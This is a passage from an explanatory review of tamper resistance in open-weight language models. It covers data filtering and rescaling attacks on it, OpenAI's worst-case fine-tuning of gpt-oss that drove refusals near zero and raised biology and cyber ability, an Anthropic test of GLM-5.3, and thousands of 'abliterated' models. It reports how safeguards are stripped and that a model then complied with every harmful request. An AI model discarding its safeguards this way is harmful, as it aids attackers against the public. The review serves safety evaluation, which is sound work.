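|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

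Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the questions it had trained on. It could also make the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once changes such as rescaling are taken into account.

That claim is stronger than these results support. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one. An attacker would also have no reason to slow the unfiltered model down. The runs were short and used the simplest form of gradient descent, in which rescaling has the same effect as choosing different learning rates for the queries and the keys. The experiment does show that part of the gap in recovery speed depended on the attacker's settings, as researchers also found when they retested earlier defences.

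Filtering faces a political objection even when it works. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that the same techniques let a developer remove any subject it considers unwanted. Anyone who edits a public dataset could even affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### Testing the worst case before release

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues asked developers to test harmful fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. That refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave after an attacker retrains it.

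The team imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning to imitate what such an attacker might do. Rewarding the model for complying brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous areas.

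For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. Some questions required the model to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory procedures. The retrained model did much better on several tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower than o3 on the team's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

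For cyberattacks, the team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, which barely helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, neither model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or misusing tools, which the extra training did not fix.

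These comparisons contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI had assessed o3 as below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, and before retraining, it was usually no better than at least one open model already available for download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not extend what was already possible.

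The study also bears on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Halving the data therefore seems to have achieved little, which fits the strict filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where it was worth removing as many as one document in twelve.

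### Is a developer's own attack an upper bound?

OpenAI's August 2025 attack was probably stronger than most outsiders could have managed. The company used its best internal training methods, and few criminals have those or a million dollars to spend on computing. Even so, the team gives good reasons why the model might have been capable of more. The training sets were small, the tools around the model were simple, and the team did not continue pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

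The team compared gpt-oss with other open models that it had not retrained, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

A developer that tests its own model also has a stake in the result. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it chose the hypothetical attacker, the tests and the threshold. SecureBio's involvement reduces this problem for biology, but an outside team free to design its own attack would reduce it more.

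The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because the weights stay the same after release while the tools and data an attacker can add to them improve. Much of the gain in biology came from web browsing, so a better search tool could raise the score without any more training. The team used o3 to create some of its training data, and an attacker in 2026 can use a stronger model. The result is best treated as an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do on the release date. A developer who wants it to hold for several years needs to leave a wide margin below the danger level, because the developer cannot recall the weights if later tests with better methods find more risk.

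Comparing a new model only with existing open ones can also let risk accumulate across releases. If each release is two points more dangerous than the last, five releases raise the level by ten points, even though each one looked acceptable. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

In September 2026, Anthropic ran a related test on GLM-5.3, a competitor's model that was already public. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Outside testing avoids the developer's bias, although Anthropic sells closed models and has its own interest in the result. Such testing can warn defenders, but it comes too late to affect the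 decision to release the model.

### Thousands of models without safeguards

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of fine-tuning it themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that their safeguards have been removed. In February 2024, Rosati's team had found 267 language models labelled "uncensored". The two counts used different labels, so an exact growth rate can't be calculated from them, but the increase is clearly large.

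Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or to write malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily break that rule. Stokel-Walker found the rule's enforcement hard to predict. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, while other models with similar descriptions stayed up. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

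The number of models is evidence of supply but much weaker evidence of harm. Different uploads can be near-copies of the same model, and the total does not show how many people use them or for what. Some uploaders say their models can write ransomware, but those statements are advertising. Anthropic's figures are better evidence because they show that a model anyone can download can do part of an attacker's work, though they still come from tests. To show actual harm, an investigator would have to connect an attack to one of these models and then ask whether the attacker could have managed just as well with something else.

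Easy access probably matters for people with little skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is a different problem. A host like Hugging Face can make the models harder for less skilled people to get by taking them down, though it can't stop anyone who already has a copy.

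### The case for open release

Open models have large benefits, so few people in this field want to ban them. Companies and researchers can run them on their own machines, adapt them to their needs and usually pay less. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that open models prevent a few companies from concentrating too much power. Research on safeguards also depends on openness. Outsiders could show that RepNoise and TAR failed, and question *Deep Ignorance*, because all three teams had released their models.

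Even models without refusals have legitimate uses. The developer of Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, says that most of the demand comes from research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Woodward agrees that such models help security professionals investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, since nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, would like users to be able to adapt a model to their own purposes without removing all of its safeguards.

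Whether the benefits of openness outweigh the risks depends heavily on what the model can do. They easily justify releasing a model that writes rude jokes or mediocre scam emails, but that case is much harder to make for one that could help a novice cause a pandemic. The disagreement is also partly commercial. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips and bought Hugging Face, wants the United States to develop more open models. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, favours more caution.
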